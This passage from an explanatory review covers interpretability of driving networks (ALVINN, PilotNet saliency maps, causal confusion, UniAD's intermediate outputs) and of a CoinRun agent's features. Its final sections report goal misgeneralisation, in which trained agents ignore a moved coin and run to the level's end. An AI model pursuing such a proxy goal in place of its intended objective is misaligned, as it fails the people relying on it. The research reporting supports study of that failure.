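This is much stronger evidence that the network uses a feature than a picture of its weights would be. ALVINN has only one hidden layer, so these contributions, together with a constant, determine each output unit's activation. However, Pomerleau varied only the road's position and angle, so the results don't show how a unit responds to shadows or parked cars, or which visual property of the road activates it. He also noted that the method needs properties that vary smoothly, which are harder to find in tasks such as recognising letters.

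### PilotNet's design and target

NVIDIA's network, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet, is convolutional and much larger than ALVINN. Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid writing code to recognize lane markings, guard rails and other cars. The first of PilotNet's nine layers rescales the pixel values by a rule that training does not change. Five convolutional layers follow, then three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the activations from the layer before. The table describes the convolutional layers for a 200 × 66 pixel input image. The last two columns are calculated from the filter sizes and steps, assuming that filters stay inside the image.

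| Convolutional layer | Filter size | Step | Positions (width × height) | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×5 | 2 | 98 × 31 | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 5×5 | 2 | 47 × 14 | 13 pixels |
| 3 | 5×5 | 2 | 22 × 5 | 29 pixels |
| 4 | 3×3 | 1 | 20 × 3 | 45 pixels |
| 5 | 3×3 | 1 | 18 × 1 | 61 pixels |

Each activation in the last convolutional layer can therefore depend on a region almost as high as the image and nearly a third as wide. The network has about 250,000 weights but 27 million connections, because it applies each filter at many positions.

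The output is a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 per metre, and a gentler bend of 500 metres gives 0.002. The output is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. 1/r is a better target than r because r becomes infinite when the car drives straight, while 1/r passes smoothly through 0. Training minimises the average squared difference between the network's output and the 1/r value from the human driver's steering.

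By late March 2016, the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, in weather ranging from clear to snowy. From these recordings, the team kept only the parts where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten images per second, and included extra images of bends so that the network would not favour driving straight.

### Training the network to recover from mistakes

Human drivers usually stay near the centre of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. If a network is trained only on these recordings, a small error might produce a view unlike its training images and lead to a larger error. To prevent this, Bojarski and colleagues added images that showed the road as if the car had drifted sideways or turned slightly off course. The target for each image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction in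 two seconds.

Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the central one, supplied some of the shifted views. The team produced the rest by transforming the images as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground. This works well for the road surface but distorts trees, poles and other cars. In 2016 the team thought these distortions did little harm, but it later found networks that used them as a steering cue.

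*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test that shows why adding both shifted and rotated images mattered. A small wheeled robot steered by a trained network followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The training images had included sideways shifts but no rotations. The team simulated rotations by moving all the pixels left or right by the same amount, and after training on these images, the network could keep the robot on the path.

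The team first tested PilotNet in a simulator built from recorded video, which transformed each frame to match where the network had steered. If the simulated car moved more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator recentred it and counted an intervention. The score assumed that each intervention would take a human driver six seconds:

autonomy = 1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / total time

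Ten interventions in 600 seconds would give a score of 90%. On the road, the team measured the share of time the network steered, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. It was about 98% on a typical drive near NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, so a person steered for about 12 seconds in every ten minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a multi-lane highway without an intervention, somewhat farther than early versions, which averaged about 6 miles (10 kilometres) between interventions on the same highway.

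### Feature maps for a road and a forest

These results show that PilotNet can steer well enough on many roads, but not what it computes to do so. To start investigating this, Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activations in its first two convolutional layers for two images. The activations clearly traced the outline of an unpaved road, but were mostly noise for an image of a forest. The researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned to detect useful road features from steering angles alone, since they had never trained it to detect outlines.

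The pictures show that the early layers contain information about the road's outline. They are weaker evidence that training put it there or that any unit detects roads. Each unit in these layers covers an area only 5 or 13 pixels across, so it can respond to small edges and textures but not to the shape of a whole road. An edge filter with hand-set weights would also trace the border between a pale track and dark grass, and would respond to leaves and branches throughout a forest picture. Comparing the network with an untrained copy would show what training contributed.

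### A map of the regions that matter

The team then developed a way to highlight the parts of an image that most influence the steering. Such a picture is called a saliency map. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, compute it from the convolutional layers:

1. Average the activations of all the units in each layer, which gives one map per layer.
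2. Enlarge the map for the last layer to the size of the map for the layer below.
3. Multiply the two maps together, position by position.
4. Enlarge the result and multiply it by the map for the next layer down, and continue until the result is as large as the input image.
5. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose an upper layer has two positions, each of which covers two positions in the layer below.

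| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Average of the upper layer | 0, 2 |
| Enlarged | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| Average of the lower layer | 3, 1, 0, 4 |
| Product | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| Rescaled | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The lower layer has a strong activation of 3 at the first position, but the method removes it because the upper layer is inactive there. The upper layer alone narrows the location only to the last two positions, and the lower layer narrows it further to the fourth.

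Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) explain the reasoning behind this in *VisualBackProp*. They expect deeper layers to contain less information irrelevant to the output, but those layers are too coarse to locate anything precisely. Multiplying the maps keeps the selectivity of the deeper layers and the fine detail of the earlier ones. The method takes less computation than running the network, so it can work in a moving car. It was also about ten times faster than layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method, and gave similar results.

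The same paper contains a mathematical analysis that makes clear what the map leaves out. Information from a pixel reaches the last convolutional layer along many paths, each of which passes through one unit per layer. For a pixel with value X, the paper defines its actual contribution to that layer as

X × (sum over paths of the product of w × a / (a + b) at each step)

where w is the weight of a connection, a is the activation of the unit it leads to, and b is a constant that the unit subtracts from its input. The saliency map instead gives, apart from a constant factor,

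X × (sum over paths of the product of a at each step)

Because the second formula has no weights, a path can raise a pixel's saliency even if one of its connections has a weight close to zero, as long as the units along the path are active for other reasons.

Both formulas also ignore the fully connected layers, which turn the last convolutional layer's activations into a steering command. Two networks with identical convolutional layers would therefore have the same saliency maps, even if their later layers made one steer by the left lane line and the other by the right. Training fits all the layers together, so features that remain strong in the last convolutional layer are probably useful for steering. Some may not be, since Hermann and Lampinen found that training only partly suppresses features a task doesn't need.

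### Shifting the salient regions

Because of these gaps, the map alone doesn't show whether the highlighted regions affect the steering. Bojarski and colleagues tested this separately. They marked the pixels whose saliency was above a threshold, expanded the marked regions by 30 pixels, and treated the rest as background. They then shifted the salient regions, the background or the whole image sideways by various distances and recorded the median change in 1/r over 200 images.

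Shifting the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. A sideways shift suits this test because it resembles the view from a car pointing slightly off course, which PilotNet had learned to correct. This is solid evidence that the steering depends mainly on the position of what is in the salient regions.

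But the expanded regions are large. If they grow by 30 pixels on every side, a salient line one pixel wide becomes a band 61 pixels wide, or 31% of the image's width. Two such bands that don't overlap take up 61%. The researchers chose the amount by experiment, to allow for the larger receptive fields of deeper layers, and the receptive field of the last convolutional layer is exactly 61 pixels wide. The expansion is therefore reasonable, but the shifted regions contain much more than the objects that the map highlights. The researchers also didn't compare the effect with that of shifting other regions of the same size, such as randomly placed bands near the road, so it is unclear how much of it depends on the map highlighting the right pixels.

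Even a perfect choice of region would not identify the feature a network uses. Suppose a white line runs along the side of a road, and grass begins 10 pixels to the right of it. One network steers by the line and another by the edge of the grass. Shifting a 61-pixel band centred on the line moves both the line and the grass edge, so both networks change their steering in the same way, although the second has no feature for lane lines. A researcher could tell the networks apart by painting over the line and leaving the grass in place, but this would not show which units are responsible.

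### What the highlighted regions have in common

In one street scene, the saliency map highlighted lane lines and the bottoms of cars. On a street without lane markings, it highlighted the parked cars along the side, and on another road, the grass at the edge. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type the team believed was absent from the training data. Bojarski and colleagues conclude that PilotNet learned to recognise relevant objects, including some that engineers would have had trouble anticipating.

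The most informative example is in the street scene, where the map did not highlight a painted line from a pedestrian crossing that ran almost horizontally across the image. A horizontal line looks almost the same when the car moves sideways, so it gives little information about how to steer. If the network responded to every painted line, the map would have highlighted this one too. The network seems to have learned to separate useful markings from useless ones, although nobody had labelled either.

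Units that respond to steep and diagonal edges but not to horizontal ones would produce this selectivity without any concept of a lane or a crossing. Bojarski and colleagues observed in 2020 that the lower parts of parked cars, where the visible road surface ends, guided the network on a residential street. Lane lines, grass verges and the bottoms of cars could therefore activate the same boundary units, without any unit that detects cars. The published maps can't distinguish this from separate detectors for each kind of object, because the first step in making them averages all the units in a layer. The maps are also a small number of selected examples.

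*Deep Steering* (2017) applies the saliency method to a different steering network and reports that it highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley. These results are similar to PilotNet's, but they come from the same kind of map and have the same limits. In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) copied PilotNet's architecture and trained it to steer a model car, which stayed on an indoor track for more than ten minutes at moderate speed. They were testing whether a cheap computer could run the network fast enough, so they did not examine its features.

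Bojarski and colleagues argued in 2020 that large networks are too complex for people to understand in detail, and that high performance makes this unavoidable. Pomerleau had thought that his much smaller networks could be understood. The original PilotNet has far fewer weights than InceptionV1, whose curve detectors researchers rebuilt by hand, so a similar study of PilotNet's boundary features should be feasible.

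## Shortcut features in driving networks, and the intermediate outputs added to prevent them

PilotNet predicted only steering, from one image at a time. A network that also controls the brakes and throttle needs more information, such as the car's speed, but some of this information reveals what the driver is already doing. Drivers usually keep doing what they did a moment ago, so the network can easily predict the next action by copying the current one. This is a shortcut feature, because it stops working once the network drives and there is no driver to copy.

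### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks with the same design that learn to drive by predicting a person's actions. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the first learns to brake only when the light is already on, so it fails on the road. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light.

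Testing a network on new recordings doesn't reveal that it relies on the brake indicator light. Suppose a camera takes ten images per second for 100 seconds, and the driver brakes once, for 5 seconds, to let a pedestrian cross. Network A brakes whenever the light is on. Each image shows the result of the previous action, so A is wrong only on the first image of braking and the first image after it, or 2 images out of 1,000. Network B brakes when it detects a pedestrian, but makes 10 mistakes at random. A's error is 0.2% and B's is 1%. New recordings would give similar results, because the drivers in them also keep braking after they start. But if A drives the car and starts with the brakes off, the light never comes on and A never brakes.

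The usual measure is

held-out error = average of loss(π(x), a)

where π is the network, and the situations x and actions a come from a person's driving. When the network drives, its own actions determine which situations come next, and the light no longer predicts what a good driver would do.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in which two networks learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both learned from the same kind of images, but one also received the car's past positions. The experiment measured their prediction error as perplexity, where lower is better.

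| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse than the other network. The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 for the network with more information and 2.55 for the other, and the comparison doesn't prove that the network with more information was copying past actions.

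De Haan and colleagues tested this more directly in two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they printed the previous action on the screen as a number. Networks that saw the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the number lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in actual play. The networks had the same design and demonstrations, so this is strong evidence that the extra information caused the failure.

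Their remedy is to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is a list of input variables, and G is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero. G takes random values during training. Afterwards, the researchers test different values of G in the task to see which earn the most reward. With 30 variables there are about a billion subsets, so they fit a linear model that estimates how much each variable helps. In MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap within tens of attempts.

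For the Atari games, the researchers first trained a separate model to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the method kept the numbers that encoded the ball and paddles and dropped those that encoded the printed digit. This shows which information the chosen network needs, but its features no longer come from end-to-end training, and the compression lowered the scores. The method also depends on each variable representing one thing. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar variables together, the average reward fell from −137 to −145. Trying out subsets of variables on a real road would be dangerous because some might leave out pedestrians. The paper also describes a version that asks an expert what to do instead of trying out subsets, but this did not work for the Atari games.

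### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault in a network that drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network receives a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and controls the steering, throttle and brake. It learned from a program that drives with full knowledge of the simulated town.

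If the driving program that a network learns to imitate waits at a red light for 30 seconds, a recording with ten images per second contains about 300 images with a speed of zero, and the program presses the throttle only at the end. The network can therefore match the program on more than 99% of these images by staying still whenever its speed is zero, without detecting the traffic light. But a car that follows this rule never moves again after it stops, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

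More training data made the network worse at driving through an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic. It completed 90.7% of routes there after training on 10 hours of driving, but only 55.3% after 100 hours, and the share of routes on which it ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. In the town and weather it had trained on, both versions completed at least 96%. A car can run out of time for reasons other than standing still, but a separate count of cars that had stood still for at least eight seconds also rose with the amount of data. The researchers attribute this to extra recordings adding mostly ordinary driving and few unusual situations.

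To reduce the problem, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. Both tasks use the same image features, so this encourages the network to learn visual clues to speed, such as free space ahead. The car measures its own speed, so this target needs no human labels. With 10 hours of training data, adding speed prediction raised the success rate in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and the researchers did not test whether the controller used the new features.

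The network also learned to respond to traffic lights without labels for them, but mainly in the town where it had trained. After training on 100 hours of data, it ran 27% of red lights in that town, compared with 83% for an older network whose demonstrations never included stopping at them. In a new town and new weather, it ran 78% and the older network ran 82%. Its response to red lights may therefore have depended partly on details of the first town.

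### Features and maps as extra targets

Speed is a single number, so it gives training little information about the scene. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks*, used much richer targets. They trained a steering network to match the activations of two existing networks: PSPNet, which labels the regions of an image, and FlowNet2, which estimates how each part of the image moves between frames. The loss is

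L = steering error + α × (speed and torque errors) + β × Σ ‖Φ(e) − Ψ(f)‖²

where e is a layer's activations in the steering network and f is the matching layer's activations in one of the other two. Φ and Ψ convert them to the same size. The researchers match early, middle and late layers, and discard the two extra networks after training, so the finished network runs as fast as before.

Matching features lowered the average steering error by 5% on one dataset, from 1.71 to 1.62, and by 12% on another, from 0.80 to 0.70. Using both networks and all three levels worked best. Hou and colleagues also tried training the steering network to label image regions first and then to steer, but this lowered the error on the first dataset by only 0.002, from 1.715 to 1.713.

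The paper's main improvements over earlier work, 12.8% and 52.1%, come partly from a deeper network. Feature matching accounts for about 38% of the first improvement and 12% of the second. Feature matching needs no new labels for the driving images, because PSPNet was already trained on other labelled images. But the experiments measured only prediction error on held-out recordings, so they don't show whether feature matching prevents shortcuts when the network drives.

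In *NEAT*, Chitta, Prakash and Geiger (2021) tested their networks by having them drive in CARLA. NEAT receives the car's speed, the next point on its route and images from three cameras. For any position on the ground and any time up to a few steps ahead, it predicts whether the position contains road, an obstacle, a red light, a green light or none of these. It also predicts how far the position is from the car's planned path. The network therefore learns a labelled overhead map and a plan together.

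The researchers compared NEAT with several versions of another network, AIM. They scored each network by multiplying the percentage of each route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations, then averaging the results over 42 routes.

| Network | Extra training target | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | None | 51.3 |
| AIM | Labelled camera image | 58.0 |
| AIM | Labelled overhead map | 60.6 |
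| AIM | Labelled camera image and depth | 64.9 |
| NEAT | Labelled overhead map | 65.1 |

All the extra targets helped AIM. The program that supplied the demonstrations scored only 62.7. Training NEAT with the map target improved its driving score by 30% over training without it. Both networks drove much worse on a separate set of secret routes, where NEAT scored 21.8 and the version of AIM with depth scored 19.4.

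NEAT checks 512 positions on its map in front of the car and, if any of them is a red light, sends a signal to the controller that sets the brake and throttle. In experiments, this signal was important for driving performance.

But an extra target doesn't guarantee a better plan. When Chitta and colleagues kept the map target but planned the path directly from the network's earlier features, the score fell to 33.6, well below AIM's score without any extra target. This version also discarded the map after training, losing the red-light signal, which may explain some of the drop.

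The simulator provides the labels automatically. On real roads, someone has to label the obstacles and traffic lights, and the road area has to come from laser scans or detailed maps. But NEAT drove better without a separate class for lane markings, which an engineer might consider essential.

### UniAD and the car's own speed

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, a system with many more intermediate outputs. UniAD converts camera images into an overhead grid of features. Separate modules then detect and track other road users, map lanes and crossings, predict where each road user will go, and predict which parts of the grid they will occupy. A final module plans the car's path.

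The modules pass on lists of numbers called queries, which can carry more information than a finished box around a car. The planner uses a query for the car itself, which has already interacted with those for the other road users and the map. It also reads the overhead features directly. The occupancy prediction has a further role, because the system adjusts the planned path τ̂ to the path τ that minimises

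λ₁ × distance(τ, τ̂) + λ₂ × penalty for passing near occupied positions

The occupancy prediction can therefore change where the car goes. The queries used to produce the road map can also influence the plan, even though the planner does not receive the finished map as input.

Training UniAD requires boxes around road users, labels that track them over time, and detailed maps. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much camera input helps planners like this. It uses nuScenes, a dataset of real driving in which the car goes straight in about 74% of the data. It compares UniAD with Ego-MLP, which has no cameras and receives only the car's motion and a driving command, and with BEV-Planner, which uses cameras but trains without human labels.

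| Planner | Receives the car's speed and motion in the planner | Distance from the human driver's path | Collisions | Crossings of the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| BEV-Planner | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| BEV-Planner | No | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |

A planner without cameras did as well as UniAD or better on the two standard measures, distance and collisions. Li and colleagues added the last column because those measures barely penalise a path that leaves the road. UniAD crossed the road edge about half as often as the other two planners, which suggests that its intermediate targets help, although the planners also differ in design.

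Li and colleagues also tested VAD, a system that detects objects and maps the road before it plans. When they added artificial snow to the images, the accuracy of its road map fell from 47.0 to 29.4, but its collision rate barely changed, from 0.33% to 0.32%. Blank images made detection and mapping fail completely, yet the planned paths were only slightly worse. Setting the car's speed to an impossible 100 metres per second made the paths very unrealistic. VAD's objects and road map were therefore decodable, but on this dataset the plan depended much more on the car's own motion, so adding intermediate outputs had not prevented the shortcut.

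These tests compare planned paths with recordings, so they have the same weakness as held-out error. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD's developers had not shown it working in tests where its own actions determine what happens next.

### Information lost before the planner

The main argument against fixed intermediate outputs is that they can discard information the planner needs. For example, a planner that receives only a list of cars and people gets the same list whether or not a ball is rolling into the road, so it has to plan the same path in both cases. Codevilla and colleagues similarly argue that systems built around a fixed list of causes may leave some out, and that later steps can't recover an object the detector missed.

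Giving the planner the full activations along with the intermediate outputs preserves information that those outputs leave out. But the planner can then work without the intermediate outputs, so training has to encourage their use. The presence of detectors and maps in UniAD and VAD therefore doesn't by itself show that the planner relies on them.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that UAD, a system trained without human 3D labels, had a collision rate of 0.43% three seconds ahead, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD. The comparison with UniAD used recorded driving. In simulation, UAD also beat VAD by 41 points on the driving score. Good planning therefore does not always require detailed labels, though they may still make a system easier to check or reduce errors that these scores miss.

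Information can also get lost in the planner. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that UniAD compresses all its information about the scene into a single query. The paper tested a new method of choosing the car's speed, which scores the options by several criteria. With UniAD's original planner, this method lowered the driving score from 45.12 to 40.50. With a planner that has a separate query for each criterion, the score rose to 59.44. This supports the argument that one query was too narrow for this method, but the single query doesn't account for all of UniAD's weakness, because the original planner reached 56.44 when the researchers had it predict the shape of the path separately from its timing.

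### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent research systems still differ in how many intermediate outputs they keep. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats UniAD as a turning point because it organised detection, mapping and prediction around the final plan. *UniTeD* (2026) keeps perception outputs but generates them together with the plan instead of passing them to a planner. *MOJITO* (2026) argues for a similar change, objecting that most systems, including newer ones that use language models to interpret the scene, send information only from perception to planning.

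*AutoE2E* (2026) removes most of UniAD's intermediate tasks. It keeps an overhead grid of camera features, takes navigation information as an input, and plans the car's path directly. Its one auxiliary task is to reconstruct the route. The paper reports that AutoE2E's error three seconds ahead is about one fifth of UniAD's, but says this does not show that its design is better, because only AutoE2E had been trained on the type of data used in the test.

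Researchers are still trying to reduce shortcuts. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) keeps what a system learns from the scene separate from what it learns from the car's own motion, and measures how much the plan depends on that motion. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze data to discourage causal confusion.

Commercial systems may differ from these designs. In 2023, Hu and colleagues described products from Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA as networks with shared features and a separate output branch for each task. In such a design, the picture of nearby cars on a driver's screen doesn't show which information the planner uses. The planner could use the detected cars directly, use only the shared features from which they were detected, or depend mostly on the car's own speed.

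### Changing features inside robot models

Researchers have recently begun to test internal features in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* noted that relatively little work had been done on interpreting networks for robotics. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the papers introducing several well-known robot systems, including RT-1 and ALOHA, did not analyse internal representations. RT-1's paper did, however, include pictures of attention.

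*RoboIRS* (2026) describes several studies that have since gone further. One used sparse autoencoders to separate features for movements that transfer to new situations from features for particular training episodes the model had memorised. It then confirmed that changing selected features changed the robot's behaviour. Another steered a robot during a task by making small linear changes to activations. These experiments test whether the network uses a feature, not just whether the feature can be decoded.

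The methods can still miss information that matters for movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five models by Grant and others, which found that averaging activations over all a model's tokens destroys information needed for action, even when an autoencoder reconstructs the activations well. For example, if one token has the value 1 for an obstacle on the left and another has the value 0 for clear space on the right, their average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if the obstacle is on the right, although the robot then needs to move the other way.

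Few published studies have made similar changes inside driving networks and measured the effect on driving. Most of the evidence comes from changing the network's inputs, as Li and colleagues did, or from adding and removing training targets, as Chitta and colleagues did.

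## A game-playing agent trained from pixels on CoinRun

Researchers have made such changes inside networks that play simple video games, where they can run thousands of levels and count what goes wrong. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a randomly generated level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it gets a reward for reaching the coin instead of being shown the correct actions. Training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely.

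Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a convolutional network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. The network receives one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory, so two small squares in the corner of the image show the character's speed. It has two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each of nine actions. The value, or critic, estimates future reward, multiplied by 0.999 for each step of delay. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Training uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's actions.

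### Splitting a layer into features

The team studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 units. To find the features that matter to the critic, they first calculated how much each activation contributes to the value. If F is the part of the network between this layer and the value, the contribution of activation aᵢ is

aᵢ × average of ∂F/∂aᵢ as all the activations grow together from 0 to their actual size

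These contributions add up to the difference between the actual value and the value when every activation is 0. Suppose F = a₁ × a₂, with activations of 2 and 3. The slope for a₁ grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so a₁ contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. By the same calculation, a₂ also contributes 3, and the total is 6, which matches F. Using only the final slopes would give 6 for each and count the value twice.

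The researchers put the contributions from a few thousand images into a table with one column per unit, then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each row as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern is a direction in the layer, and most of these directions were close to single units. The researchers labelled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. With four directions, they found features for saws, for coins, for enemies moving left, and for the agent or enemies moving right. When they factorised the activations instead of the contributions, using 16 directions, they also found features for the ends of platforms, walls, steps and the edges of boxes.

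The feature labels are simplified. The coin feature, for example, also responds to the corner square that turns white when the character runs right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the feature can represent coins in one part of the image and speed in another.

Feature visualisation produced only clouds of colour for this layer. The team thinks this is because the game has few visual patterns, so the network can recognise objects from small arrangements of pixels. The network's coin detector may therefore respond to a few yellow pixels next to a wall, without representing a round object.

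### Failures and misread objects

The features helped the team explain some of the agent's failures, including two in which it did not misread any object. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the character was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it had no information about the hidden saw, and the character drifted too far right to avoid it. In another level, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

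The team looked for misread objects by searching for moments when the outcome differed sharply from the critic's estimate. At one, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching character, grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the saw feature. These errors were too brief to change what the agent did. The team picked all these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often each kind of error occurs.

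### Removing the saw and enemy features

The team then tested by ablation whether the agent uses the features. To remove a feature, they changed the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored that feature's direction. They ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, grouped by what it hit.

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
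|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the saw feature, the agent hit saws about 34 times as often but avoided enemies as well as before. This is stronger evidence for the feature's label than a general drop in performance would be, because the failures involve saws specifically. Removing the feature for enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, probably because enemies can change direction.

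The last row shows that removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to saws. It raised the failure rate by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.8-point increase from making saws invisible. Repeating the edit could not raise this share beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways to detect saws. The team did not report a similar edit for the coin feature.

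### Whether readable features need varied levels

Hilton and colleagues noticed that the readable features were all at the level of objects, which is also the level at which CoinRun randomises its content. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to contain memorised arrangements of colour. It also has only a few rules, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret. The team proposed that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training examples vary enough at that level, and called this the diversity hypothesis.

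The team reasons that people can only make sense of a feature if it is fairly general, and that a network that can memorise its training levels does not need general features. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained by using irrelevant objects in the background. It is less certain that varied levels lead to features people can understand, because a feature also has to be useful for the task. The team expects variety to be enough in most cases, but not always.

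To test this, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The averages below are calculated from their published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable | Range of the four ratings |
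|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the difference isn't due to how well they learned those levels. The trend is large, but the ratings are subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features readable and the other rated 9% readable. The raters could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

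The rating criteria create some of the link between readable features and success on new levels. A feature got a lower rating if it used background objects, and a network that has memorised its levels is likely to use them. The ratings also covered only eight directions, chosen by one method, so networks trained on few levels might have readable features in other directions.

Using five convolutional layers instead of the usual 12 also seemed to help, by concentrating the object features in one layer. Feature visualisation still failed when the team tried to make the game more visually varied with randomly generated characters and objects or added noise. They suggest that variety may need to be judged by what the task requires, since the network could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts.

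The hypothesis does not appear to have been tested directly since. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun, offers indirect evidence. Agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could generalise to new ones in any of the games. But this result is about performance, and in the table above, performance on new levels rises as the number of training levels increases from 100 to 1,000, while the share of readable features does not.

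### Moving the coin

Even in a set of 100,000 CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent can therefore get every reward by going right, whether or not it responds to the coin. This is the same kind of shortcut as braking when the brake light is on.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specified. The network in which Hilton's team found the coin detector behaves the same way when the coin is placed randomly.

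An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and continued right past it, so the paper suggests that the small difference could come from that agent avoiding monsters and lava better.

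A little variety in the coin's position during training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

### Why a coin detector doesn't settle the question

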